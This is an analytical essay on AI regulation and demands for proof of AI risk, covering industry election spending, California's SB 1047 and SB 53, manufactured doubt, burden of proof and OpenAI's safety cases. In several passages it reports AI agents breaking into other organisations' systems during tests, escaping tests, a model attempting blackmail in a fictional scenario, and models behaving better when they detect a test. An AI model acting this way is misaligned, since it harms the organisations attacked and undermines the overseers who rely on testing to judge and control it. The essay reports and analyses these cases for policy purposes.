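Public First says it spent over $63 million, while Leading the Future, the industry's network, spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. People at companies with private evidence therefore paid for both sides. The filings don't show every donor, because Public First's non-profit doesn't name its donors, and Citation Needed, a project that tracks election money, found no disclosure by Leading the Future's non-profit arm.

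Leading the Future doesn't publicly ask anyone to wait for proof. Its co-leader Josh Vlasto said in CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) that lawmakers should choose the right regulatory structure "now and urgently". The group's main argument is about cost and consistency. Fox News reports that it backs candidates who oppose a patchwork of state laws, and the group's strategist Zac Moffatt calls for a "national regulatory framework". NOTUS, a political news site, calls that phrase a euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws. Steve Scalise, the Republican House majority leader, made a similar argument to CNBC, saying that state laws were "hurting innovation" without mentioning evidence of risk.

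International competition is another argument. In a statement to the Daily Caller News Foundation for *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, Moffatt spoke of an opportunity "to continue leading the world in AI". Jimmy Panetta, a Democrat the network supported, stressed American competitiveness. China is the obvious rival, although neither man named it in these statements. Someone who opposes a rule because it would help China might still oppose it if the danger were fully proven.

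The network's biggest fight was partly about how much evidence AI developers should have to report. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, had written a state AI law called the RAISE Act. Before signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul got legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and reduce its penalties, bringing it closer to California's law. Leading the Future supported the weaker version but spent about $8 million against Bores when he ran for Congress, largely because he had wanted the stronger one. He lost the primary in June, although Public First had spent $15 million on his behalf. In this fight, the network opposed reporting requirements that would have produced more evidence, but it didn't demand evidence from anyone.

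This money could still delay rules. NDTV Profit points out that a federal bill has to pass both houses of Congress and avoid a veto, so it is easier to block than to pass. If Congress overrode state laws without replacing them, it would remove existing reporting duties. However, attempts to limit state AI laws failed twice in 2025, and the campaign seems to have made some politicians more wary of the industry. After Bores' defeat, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million. Leading the Future also spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds in Florida, but he then backed state AI rules that its funders opposed.

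### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California is the clearest case of a demand for evidence followed by a delay. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models, on 29 September 2024. He then had experts study the subject, and signed a different frontier-model law, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto.

Governor Newsom commissioned the report in the same month he vetoed the bill. He asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, to produce it. They published a draft in March 2025 and the final version, by Bommasani and colleagues, in June. Five of the seventeen researchers who had asked for strong evidence in 2024 worked on the report. Its opening pages give Stanford as the only affiliation for two of them, Li and Percy Liang, although both had co-founded AI companies.

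The evidence grew while the state waited. Bommasani and colleagues say that signs of danger from biological and other weapons increased in the three months after their draft. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards. Much of this evidence came from the developers' own reports, which they could have withheld. Bommasani and colleagues still called the evidence for the worst risks inconclusive, which is one reason they recommended rules that would produce more of it.

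The two bills differ most on the duties that depend on good tests:

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than $10^{26}$ computing operations and $100 million to train | More than $10^{26}$ operations, with extra duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Safety plan | Developers publish a redacted version and follow the plan | Much the same |
| Dangerous models | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No general ban on release |
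| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including events that only raise the risk of a disaster | Usually within 15 days, mainly for events that cause death or injury, or a model's deception of its developer |

Dropping the ban on release is consistent with the complaint that tests were immature, because a developer can't easily tell whether it is breaking the law if nobody can measure the risk reliably. Outside audits also work better with established standards, but even without them, auditors could have checked whether a developer was following its own plan.

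Other changes are harder to attribute to a concern for evidence. Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 was that it singled out large models, yet SB 53 uses the same computing threshold. The expert report favoured independent checks on companies' claims, but SB 53 doesn't require any. A regulator who wants evidence should prefer SB 1047's wider definition of an incident, because near misses can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt. Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any particular bill, so their report can't have settled these choices by itself.

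SB 1047's duties would have begun in January 2025, and SB 53's began in January 2026. The veto therefore delayed safety plans and incident reports by about a year. Hardly any of the arguments for stronger evidence required this delay. The seventeen researchers, for example, had asked for strong evidence only before drastic policies. But SB 1047 combined disclosure rules with a ban on dangerous releases, and the governor couldn't sign one into law without the other.

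It is less clear that the demand for proof caused the delay. Newsom had other objections and might have vetoed the bill even if nobody had mentioned evidence. He also named experts to carry out the study he requested, and they finished within nine months, whereas Robert Kehoe's demand for proof about leaded petrol was open-ended. If Newsom would have vetoed the bill anyway, the demand for evidence may even have helped SB 53, because it produced a report that gave legislators reasons to try again.

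SB 53 required disclosure but, unlike SB 1047, did not restrict releases. That made it the better law for people who thought it too early for such restrictions, though the worse one for people who wanted outsiders to check the companies' claims. In 2026, two years after Newsom vetoed compulsory audits, California's legislature passed bills on independent assessors and AI auditors.

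## Telling manufactured doubt from honest doubt

Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford University centre on geopolitics and technology, has argued that governments needn't act on AI discrimination because there "really hasn't been massive evidence" of it. Casper and colleagues quote him as one of the people who want more evidence before new rules. He could have said this whether he had studied the research and found it weak, or disliked regulation and picked a respectable reason for opposing it.

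Knowing what a speaker stands to gain isn't enough to tell whether their doubt is honest. Paul Offit, a well-known defender of vaccine safety, has investments in the vaccine industry. Rajendra Pachauri, a former chair of the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, had investments in alternative energy. In *The Fight Against Doubt*, the philosophers de Melo-Martín and Intemann (2018) use both men as examples, according to Furman's review. A rule that excluded everyone with a financial interest would exclude mainstream scientists as well as cranks. A financial interest is a good reason to check a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

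### When dissent does harm

Philosophers of science usually welcome dissent from widely held conclusions, because scientists improve their theories by answering critics. In *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, Biddle and Leuschner (2015) argue that some dissent holds science back. They begin with the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that offered $10,000 to scientists whose results contradicted the IPCC's fourth report. The offer seems wrong, but it is hard to explain why.

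The philosophers Biddle and Leuschner looked at the quality of the research and at who would suffer if it was wrong, rather than at the dissenters' motives. The institute wanted a particular result, but many good scientists do too, and they suspect their own mistakes when an experiment doesn't confirm their theory. The institute also had political and economic motives, but a desire for money or fame can help science by drawing people to approaches that others neglect. Biddle and Leuschner accept that dissent probably does harm when the people behind it care only about money or politics. But some climate sceptics believe what they say, and outsiders can rarely prove anyone's motives.

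Their account depends on "inductive risk", the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that we should want stronger evidence that a drug has no serious side effects than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, because a mistake about the drug would be worse. People who disagree about how bad each mistake would be can honestly disagree about whether the evidence is strong enough.

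This makes it harder to say when a study is biased. Biddle and Leuschner discuss research on low doses of bisphenol A (BPA), an industrial chemical that resembles the hormone oestrogen. They report that 90% of government-funded studies linked it to harmful effects, while none of the industry-funded studies did. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that hardly responds to oestrogen.

An invented example shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose that a chemical raises the share of rats with tumours from $p_1 = 10\%$ to $p_2 = 30\%$ in an ordinary strain, but only to 12% in an insensitive one. A study compares $n = 50$ exposed rats with 50 unexposed rats and reports harm if the difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The chance that it detects the harm is about

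$$\Phi\left(\frac{p_2-p_1}{s}-1.96\right), \qquad s=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}},$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $x$.

| Strain of rat | Exposed rats with tumours | Chance that one study detects the harm | Chance that ten studies all miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30% | 73% | almost none |
| Insensitive | 12% | 5% | 60% |

A company that chose the insensitive strain could follow every statistical rule and still collect ten reassuring studies. Biddle and Leuschner, following the philosopher Torsten Wilholt, call such research biased because it breaks an explicit convention in toxicology. Experts convened by the US National Toxicology Program had said that researchers should choose animals that respond to the kind of chemical they are testing.

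The full account applies to any hypothesis $H$, but it is easiest to follow if $H$ is the claim that a product is harmful. Dissent from $H$ impedes knowledge if all of these conditions hold:

1. Wrongly rejecting $H$ would probably have severe consequences outside science, such as illness or death.
2. The dissenting research violates established scientific standards.
3. The research is intolerant of "producer risks" at the expense of "public risks". It guards against wrongly condemning the product by making it more likely that a harmful product will pass.
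4. Producers would bear most of the cost of one mistake, and the public most of the cost of the other.

Bad research can waste scientists' time if powerful people use it. In 1998 and 1999 the climate scientist Michael Mann and two colleagues published the "hockey stick" graph, which shows a sharp recent rise in Northern Hemisphere temperatures. Two critics, neither of them a climate scientist, claimed that the shape came from bad data and a statistical choice. Biddle and Leuschner say the critics had thrown out a real warming pattern as noise. In 2005 Congressman Joe Barton demanded that Mann disclose his funding sources, computer code and research history. Barton had no authority to compel an answer, but Mann still had to get legal advice. A National Academy of Sciences review later supported the graph's main finding.

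Such attacks may also frighten other scientists. Several studies found that IPCC reports had consistently underestimated carbon dioxide emissions and sea level rise. One possible reason is fear of being called alarmist, though Biddle and Leuschner admit that this is hard to establish. They also accept that harm depends on how society treats the dissent. Physicists could ignore equally bad research denying Einstein's claim that simultaneity is relative, because no industry would gain by promoting it.

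### Objections to the conditions

People who deny that HIV causes AIDS have done great harm, but their view hurts the companies that sell AIDS drugs, so it doesn't meet the third condition. The same is true of people who wrongly claim that childhood vaccines are unsafe. Miller (2021) reports in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* that de Melo-Martín and Intemann use both cases against Biddle and Leuschner. The cases don't strictly refute Biddle and Leuschner's account, because it offers only sufficient conditions. But a test that fails to identify AIDS denial as harmful would be little help to a health minister.

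The condition about scientific standards can also be hard to apply, because people may disagree about who broke them. In the hockey-stick dispute, for example, the two sides disagreed about what was signal and what was noise. Elliott's *Navigating Dissent by Managing Value Judgments* lists chemicals like BPA among the cases where people still disagree about whether the dissent is legitimate, although Biddle and Leuschner had used BPA as a clear example of bias.

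Other philosophers have tried to repair the account. Le Bihan and Amadi (2017), in *On epistemically detrimental dissent*, say that the harm comes from skewed science combined with effective publicity, and that political motives and severe consequences only make that harm more likely. Paetkau (2024), in *Inductive risk and epistemically detrimental dissent in policy-relevant science*, keeps all four conditions but treats each as a matter of degree and weighs them together.

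Miller proposes three different conditions, any of which makes dissent inappropriate. The process behind the dissent may be politically illegitimate, for example because of massive lobbying. The dissent may distribute the risks of error unfairly. Or it may rely on a standard of evidence outside the range in which researchers can learn anything useful. To illustrate the third, he describes a 2001 experiment in which nearly all the ladybirds that ate a genetically modified corn were dead after eight days. In a later experiment, an industry researcher stopped recording after seven days and found the corn safe. Miller's conditions cover more cases, but people who disagree about AI regulation will often also disagree about what is fair.

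Even a good set of conditions could do damage if people used it to silence critics. In *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects*, Siegel says that after he questioned some of anti-smoking groups' claims about second-hand smoke, people accused him of taking tobacco money and expelled him from an email list on tobacco policy. He had testified for smoking bans in more than 50 cities. The tobacco industry's history made the accusation easy to believe, even though he wanted the same laws as his accusers.

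Elliott describes a similar problem with journalists, some of whom reported a scientific consensus on the origins of COVID before there was a solid one. Some scholars call this "manufactured consensus". Elliott thinks the journalists were probably reacting in part to earlier criticism for giving climate sceptics too much attention. An earlier article, *Who's Afraid of Dissent?*, calls targeting dissent "both misguided and dangerous", but *In defense of “targeting” some dissent about science* (Nash, 2018) defends targeting some of it and says the response should depend on context.

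De Melo-Martín and Intemann would rather address why people believe bad dissent. South Africa's president Thabo Mbeki distrusted mainstream AIDS research because he suspected the scientists of racism, and he consulted dissenters instead. Furman puts the resulting avoidable deaths at 330,000. If Mbeki had trusted mainstream scientists, the dissenters would have had little influence on him.

Some disputes that appear to be about evidence are also about values. US regulators found an emergency contraceptive safe and effective for females of all ages, but the government kept restrictions on sales to girls under 17 until the courts intervened. Another safety study wouldn't have changed the minds of people who objected for moral reasons. Similarly, someone who thinks governments should never use forecasts as grounds for restricting software won't change their mind when the forecasts become more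 reliable.

Building trust is a slower and less certain remedy for AI. Elliott points out that officials have to respond to dissent long before anyone can rebuild trust. Furman adds that only experts can see many of the value judgements in technical work, so publishing them may not help ordinary people. The public would also be unwise to trust AI developers more while the developers hold most of the evidence about whether they deserve it.

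Biddle and Leuschner's conditions don't fit AI well either. They apply to people who reject a widely held conclusion, but experts have no settled view on catastrophic AI risk. Testers also have few established standards to violate. The harm from errors doesn't divide neatly between producers and the public, since patients could lose treatments if governments wrongly restricted AI, and the worst disasters would kill executives along with everyone else. Mistaken restrictions might also help some producers by keeping out competitors.

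### Five tests that don't depend on motive

An official who has to answer a demand for proof needs something easier to check than the motive behind it. The arguments above and the industry histories suggest five questions.

**Does the speaker hold the evidence it asks for?** If so, the evidence may be missing from the public record only because the speaker chose not to publish it. A speaker that doesn't hold the evidence can reasonably ask someone else to produce it. Some speakers fall in between because they could easily get the evidence but haven't looked, such as a developer with logs that none of its staff has read.

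**Does the speaker say what evidence would be enough?** *AI And The Merchants of Doubt* distinguishes doubt that assigns responsibility from doubt that disperses it. A useful doubter names a threshold, someone to do the testing and someone with the power to say no. The threshold also has to be reachable. If a speaker will accept only an actual catastrophe as proof that one is possible, the proof will come too late to prevent it.

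**Does the speaker help others obtain the evidence?** A developer can help by giving outsiders access. People with no evidence of their own can support disclosure rules or fund studies, or at least not oppose them. But the help has to suit the question. For example, outsiders can't learn how a model behaves without its safeguards from a week of ordinary customer access.

A standard of proof that changes whenever someone meets it can be a sign of manufactured doubt. But researchers sometimes have good reasons to ask for more evidence, such as a flaw in a study's method. One way to check is to ask whether the speaker would have objected to the same flaw if the study had come out the other way. It also helps to agree on the method before seeing the result, so that nobody can stop collecting data early to avoid a result they don't want.

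**Does the speaker apply the same standard to claims of benefit?** The 2025 trial of novices in a laboratory was too small to show whether AI models made no difference or doubled success on a typical task, so it proves neither danger nor safety. A consistent sceptic who rejects the result as proof of danger would also have to reject it if a company advertised it as proof that its model helps students in the laboratory.

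People on the side of caution can fail this last test as well. *Inconvenient truth and inductive risk in Covid-19 science* discusses health experts who played down how well masks work to save the masks for medical staff. Their purpose was decent, but they plausibly held an inconvenient claim to a harsher standard than they would have applied to a convenient one. An AI safety researcher who accepted every alarming result and picked apart every reassuring one would be making the same mistake.

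These questions assess a demand for evidence, and someone who makes a bad demand may still be honest. Robert Kehoe would fail several of them even if he sincerely believed that leaded petrol was safe. Failure shows that a government shouldn't wait for this speaker to be satisfied just because evidence is lacking, but it doesn't show that the product is dangerous. Companies can game the questions, for example by naming a threshold so high that no model will ever reach it. Failing the questions about both possession and help is the most serious, because nobody else can then meet the demand.

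### Four cases

The table gives rough answers for four kinds of speaker. The developer that blocks testing is imaginary, and the other three are based on real people and companies.

| Question | Developer that blocks outside tests and cites a lack of proof | Academic who doubts forecasts of catastrophe | Investor who asks for marginal risk | Developer that publishes its failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
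| Holds the evidence? | Yes | No | Mostly no | Yes |
| Says what would be enough? | Possibly | In part | Barely | In part |
| Helps others obtain it? | No | Yes | Mostly no | In part |
| Moves the standard? | Unknown | No sign of it | Too early to tell | Has changed some promises |
| Same standard for benefits? | Unknown | Mostly | No | Not always |

Google partly resembles the imaginary developer, since it opposed SB 1047 and had earlier played down the need for direct access to source code. But the best-known complaint that the bill lacked evidence came from members of Congress. A developer that both blocked tests and cited a lack of proof might have good security reasons for refusing some of them, but it could still let an inspector bound by confidentiality run them on the developer's servers. If it refused that too, its demand for proof would deserve no weight, even if its managers honestly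 thought the model was safe.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the closest real examples of the academic sceptic. Narayanan was one of the seventeen researchers who asked for strong evidence in 2024, but he was not one of the five whose company ties Casper and colleagues criticised. He and Kapoor have no secret test results, and they support transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. They are also sceptical of claims made for AI, as the title of their book, *AI Snake Oil*, suggests.

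They do less well at saying what evidence would be enough. They want a probability of extinction to rest on similar past events, which don't exist, or on a well-tested theory, which nobody may have before governments have to decide. Their standard could rule out any forecast of this kind, however large the true risk. They apply it only to estimates used to justify restricting people, but their own forecast that restrictions would probably increase the risk doesn't meet it. These faults in their argument are no reason to suspect them of manufacturing doubt.

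Martin Casado, the venture capitalist, has an open financial interest, but his demand for proof would have the same problems if he had none. He asks for evidence of a new class of risk but says little about how anyone would recognise one, and he offers no measurements of the harm he expects from regulation. He also campaigned against SB 1047, which would have produced some of the missing evidence. He could now clarify his standard by saying whether agents that break into another company's systems during a test, as in the Hugging Face attack, count as a new class of risk and, if they don't, what would.

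He may still be right about the facts. A legislator can accept his claims about election deepfakes, which outsiders can check, and still go ahead with incident reporting without waiting for him to be satisfied.

Outsiders need to know how an AI developer chose which of its failures to publish, even though a developer that publishes any looks like the opposite of a tobacco company. Anthropic reported that its model had tried to blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario, and OpenAI published six cases of misbehaviour in September 2026. Both companies now let in outside evaluators but keep some decisions about access or publication for themselves.

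To their credit, both have also named some thresholds in advance, though Anthropic released a model in 2025 before defining the next level of safeguards, which it had promised to do first. OpenAI has sometimes asked for less proof of safety than it might have. For example, it gave a fairly reassuring verdict on o3's high biology scores without explaining the verdict. Publishing bad news gives readers more reason to believe a developer's other statements but no way to check them.

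### How far the tobacco comparison holds

The comparison with tobacco holds best for private evidence. AI developers have test results, logs and unreleased models that nobody else can examine without their permission, much as cigarette companies had their own research on nicotine. But tobacco executives knew what their scientists had found, whereas an AI company's files may contain evidence of dangers that its leaders haven't recognised, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face attack.

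AI developers also have a financial stake, and the sums are larger than they were for cigarette makers. But cigarette makers could only lose from news that smoking was dangerous, while an AI developer might lose or gain from a frightening disclosure. An outsider therefore can't infer from the billions of dollars at stake whether a developer is more likely to hide a danger or exaggerate it.

The comparison with tobacco is weaker on public denial. Tobacco companies told smokers for decades that nobody had proved cigarettes harmful. Anthropic's and OpenAI's executives have said that their technology could be disastrous, and some of the best-known people warning about AI, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, helped invent it. A company can warn about AI in general and still be too reassuring about a particular model, so those warnings are no substitute for a good test report. But critics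 who say that AI companies deny the danger as tobacco companies did are wrong about what the companies have said.

There is little evidence that those demanding proof of AI risk keep shifting their standard of proof, as tobacco companies did when they answered each new kind of study with a new objection. AI developers have weakened some of their safety promises without clearly announcing it, which is a related fault, but most of the prominent demands for proof have come from other people. There is also little evidence of funded distraction. Technology companies fund many academics, but so far nobody has shown that the money pays for doubt.

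Cigarettes had already killed a great many people by the time the industry asked for more research. AI agents have broken into other organisations' systems, but the mass deaths that worry legislators haven't happened and may never happen. This makes honest doubt much more reasonable than it was about smoking in 1965. It also makes waiting for direct proof more dangerous. Casper and colleagues quote Oreskes and Conway's remark that "you can never prove anything about the future", and the first direct proof of a catastrophe would come only when it happened.

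Scientists also agree much less about AI than they did about smoking. Someone who doubts that AI will cause mass casualties isn't contradicting anything comparable to the Surgeon General's 1964 report. On narrower questions, the evidence has changed. After the events of 2026, anyone who says there is no evidence that AI agents escape from tests is denying something the developers themselves have reported.

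Leaded petrol in 1925 is a closer precedent for AI than tobacco, because scientists couldn't yet say what a useful product would do to the public, and the industry went on to produce most of the data. The main difference is that Kehoe said the product was safe, whereas AI developers often say theirs may not be. Legislators can use this precedent without showing that anyone is lying, by asking who will measure the risks and whether those people will depend on the industry for data, as nearly everyone studying lead did until Clair Patterson.

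## Who should have to prove what?

An official who decides that a demand for proof is honest still has to decide how strong the proof must be and who must supply it. People often treat these as one question. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If the government must be 95% sure of the danger before restricting it, the model stays in use. If the developer must show with 95% certainty that the model is safe, it can't be used yet. The standard is 95% in both cases, but who bears the burden of proof determines what happens to every model whose chance of being dangerous is between 5% and 95%.

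Lawyers also divide the burden of proof into two parts. The burden of production is the duty to put evidence forward. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the evidence presented is inconclusive. A law could require developers to hand over their test results and still require the government to prove danger before it bans anything.

### How strong the evidence should be

Richard Rudner compared drugs with belt buckles to argue that we should demand more evidence when a mistake would be worse. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), the philosopher Heather Douglas pointed out that scientists have to decide how much evidence to demand long before they reach a conclusion. One of her examples is a study of rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists disagreed about which of the same rat liver slides showed cancer, and a later review for the paper industry counted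 fewer tumours than the original study. A pathologist who calls doubtful slides cancerous will miss fewer real tumours but raise more false alarms.

AI testers make similar choices when they decide whether an agent was trying to escape or made a mistake. If the developer does the scoring, it has already made part of the regulator's decision.

The right threshold for acting follows from the costs of the two possible errors. Let $p$ be the chance that a system is dangerous, $A$ the cost of regulating it if it is safe, and $B$ the cost of leaving it alone if it is dangerous, after subtracting what the rule itself would have cost. On average, a decision to regulate loses $(1-p)A$ through error and a decision to do nothing loses $pB$. The government should act when $pB$ is larger, which means when

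$$p > \frac{A}{A+B}.$$

The threshold is 95% only if $A$ is 19 times $B$. Someone who wants 95% certainty before any rule against catastrophic weapons therefore implies that regulating a safe model would be 19 times as bad as failing to stop a dangerous one. If $B$ is 49 times $A$, the threshold is 2%.

The threshold also depends on the rule. In the invented figures below, a dangerous model would do 1,000 units of harm. A permanent ban prevents all of it but costs 500 in lost benefits. A temporary ban costs 50. A review after a year establishes whether the model is dangerous, and the ban continues only if it is. A duty to report tests and incidents costs 2 and lets officials prevent a quarter of the harm.

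| Rule | Cost if the model is safe ($A$) | Net loss without the rule if it is dangerous ($B$) | Act if the chance of danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Ban with a review after a year | 50 | 500 | 9% |
| Duty to report | 2 | 248 | 0.8% |

An official who puts the danger at 5% should reject both bans and adopt the reporting duty. This arithmetic underlies Casper and colleagues' view that process rules need less evidence than substantive ones. But a rule that imposes little burden has a low threshold only if it works. If developers responded to the reporting duty by avoiding tests, so that it prevented only 1% of the harm, its threshold would rise to 20%. Similarly, the review makes the temporary ban easier to justify only if somebody produces the missing evidence during the year.

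Scientific habits can hide the choice of a threshold for proof. The 2025 trial of novices in a laboratory estimated that AI models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. Because that range includes 1, many scientists would say the trial found no significant effect. But if it is a 95% range, and a reader had no opinion beforehand, the same figures imply about an 85% chance that the models helped at all and a 13% chance that they at least doubled success. An official willing to act on a 2% chance of a doubling would already have enough evidence, though she would still have to judge what a doubling on the trial's harmless tasks meant for real weapons.

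The formula doesn't give values for $p$, $A$ or $B$, and people disagree about all three. Those who fear that early rules will lock in bad policy give $A$ a high value. Someone who treats human extinction as an unlimited loss gets a threshold of zero, and could use any guess to justify any rule. S. J. Green, the former tobacco researcher, called demands for scientific proof a formula for delay. He thought governments should instead do what was "reasonable in the circumstance", as Casper and colleagues quote him. The threshold formula does show that people who differ over what is reasonable must disagree about at least one of $p$, $A$ and $B$.

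### Precedents for putting the burden on the party with the knowledge

In 1722 a chimney sweep's boy in London found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and kept them. The goldsmith did not produce the stones in court, so the judge told the jury to assume they were the finest that would fit the setting. Lawyers call this an adverse inference, and courts still draw it when a party destroys or withholds evidence.

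The inference is reasonable only if guilty parties lose evidence more often than innocent ones. Suppose companies with damaging records lose them half the time, and companies with harmless records lose them 5% of the time. A loss then multiplies the odds of guilt by ten, which would raise a 20% probability of guilt to 71%. If routine deletion removes both kinds of record equally often, the loss is not evidence of guilt. Since 2015, US federal courts have let juries presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them meant to keep them from its opponent. In 2023, the judge in an antitrust case between Epic Games and Google let the jury draw this inference because Google had allowed employees' chats to be deleted automatically. Epic won, but it is not known how much the missing chats affected the verdict.

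Regulators can use adverse inferences too. When the US Commerce Department investigates whether a foreign company is selling goods at unfairly low prices, it asks the company for its costs and prices. If the company doesn't cooperate, the department may rely on the available facts that count against the company, which usually means a higher duty. If an AI regulator had the same power and knew which test to ask for, it could treat a refused test as a failed one unless the developer had a good reason for refusing.

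Drug law goes further, because a company has to supply evidence before anyone accuses it of anything. The law Congress passed in 1938, after the elixir sulfanilamide deaths, let a company start selling a drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. From 1960, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept the sedative thalidomide off the US market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries. In 1962 Congress required companies to wait for approval and to show in controlled trials that a drug worked. Officials then applied the new standard to about 3,400 products already on sale and found more than 1,000 of them ineffective.

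The law also gave the FDA evidence that doctors lacked. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 74 antidepressant trials with what medical journals had published about them. The FDA had judged 51% of the trials positive, but 94% of the published trials appeared positive. Companies could leave an unfavourable trial out of the journals more easily than out of an application to the FDA.

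This system's drawbacks are harder to measure. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs and done patients more harm than good. Other researchers blamed part of the fall on a shortage of promising ideas. Approval also doesn't guarantee safety. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

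The European Union applied a weaker version to chemicals in 2007, under the slogan "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it and submit safety data, with more data for larger amounts. Unlike American officials under the 1976 law, European officials don't have to show anything before requiring this data. Companies have registered more than 20,000 substances.

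After a company registers a substance, the authorities still have to show, for most substances, that the risk is unacceptable before they can restrict it. The company therefore bears the burden of production, while the government keeps the burden of persuasion. Companies have to justify each use only for a short list of especially worrying substances. The data they submit are often poor. About three-quarters of the files that the European Chemicals Agency checked in 2018 lacked important safety information, although the overall share was probably lower because the agency had picked many of those files on suspicion of gaps. The law originally required it to check just 5% of files. Legislators who copied this rule for AI would get more evidence, but they would also have to pay for staff to review it.

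### Objections to making developers prove safety

Nobody can prove that a general-purpose system is safe. A drug company tests its product on patients with a particular disease, but people use the same AI model to write poems, run businesses and look for security flaws. A developer can't list every use in advance, and a model that detects a test may behave better during it than it would otherwise.

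This is a good reason not to ask developers for proof of overall safety. A standard that no developer can meet is a ban, and a government that sets one should have to meet the higher threshold for justifying a ban. But a developer can support narrower claims, for example that agents in training cannot reach the internet, and outsiders can test such a claim by trying to break it. A list of narrow claims may still omit a danger that nobody has thought of.

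Rich companies can also bear the burden more easily. Evidence that costs $20 million to produce adds 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but triples the cost of a $10 million one. The European chemicals law reduces this problem by requiring less data on small quantities and making companies that register the same substance share some test results. AI developers couldn't share results as easily, because each model is different, but they could share test methods. Exempting small developers would save them money but risk missing a small, dangerous model. Governor Newsom raised that concern about SB 1047.

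The most awkward objection is that a company that supplies the proof can also shape it. In the 1970s, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories did more than a third of American toxicology testing, mostly for the companies that made the products. Investigators found that it had invented results, and a jury convicted three of its former executives in 1983. Regulators responded to such cases by setting rules for laboratory records and inspecting laboratories. Inspectors can catch invented data, but they may not notice that a company chose an insensitive strain of rat or didn't try hard to draw out an AI model's dangerous skills.

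### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI has accepted part of the burden in principle. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by earning rewards for success. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits it will struggle to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

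Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). AI researchers took up the idea much later. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI had also begun to act on the principle before it published the guidelines. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that in August the company held back its largest planned training run while it looked for "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that its models would do what people intended.

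*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, describes the guidelines more fully. The safety case has to cover how the company trains the model to behave, confines it, and monitors it. Another member of the team then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent report, to which the people running the training must reply. A head or vice-president of research, the head of safety, and the chief scientist review the result, and any one of them can veto the training run.

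Some of the requirements address what went wrong before the attack on Hugging Face. Training must stop automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, and the company must keep agents' logs in a form that nobody can alter. If someone discovers a flaw that undermines the safety case, such as a new security hole, the company must be ready to pause every run that depends on that safety case. Auditors should get enough access to check the argument, and the public should get the findings after a serious incident.

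On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as part of the company's new processes. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. The company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The research team therefore has to persuade its own managers, who also want the model finished, whereas drug law would require it to persuade an official who gained nothing from the sale.

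### What critics say about safety cases that companies write themselves

The worst precedent comes from military aviation. In 2006 a fire destroyed a British Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had written a safety case for the Nimrod two years earlier. In an official 2009 review, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the company had left about 40% of the hazards open, and that the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. He concluded that a careful safety case would have caught the fire risk.

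Safety engineers call a document that only confirms what its writers already believed "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues worry that AI safety cases could become paper safety. They object that AI researchers mostly use safety cases to justify releasing a finished model in which testers have found nothing wrong. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not just because it didn't crash in tests. Feakins and colleagues also criticise a published template for giving no argument to connect its test evidence to its claim that a model posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack.

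They made these criticisms in March, and OpenAI's guidelines answer some of them by requiring a safety case during training. A safety case for reinforcement learning still comes late, because by then the developer has already chosen the model's design and most of its training text. According to Feakins and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has a different worry: he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development. Both could be right, since a team that has to argue that a model is safe may collect plenty of evidence and still interpret it too favorably.

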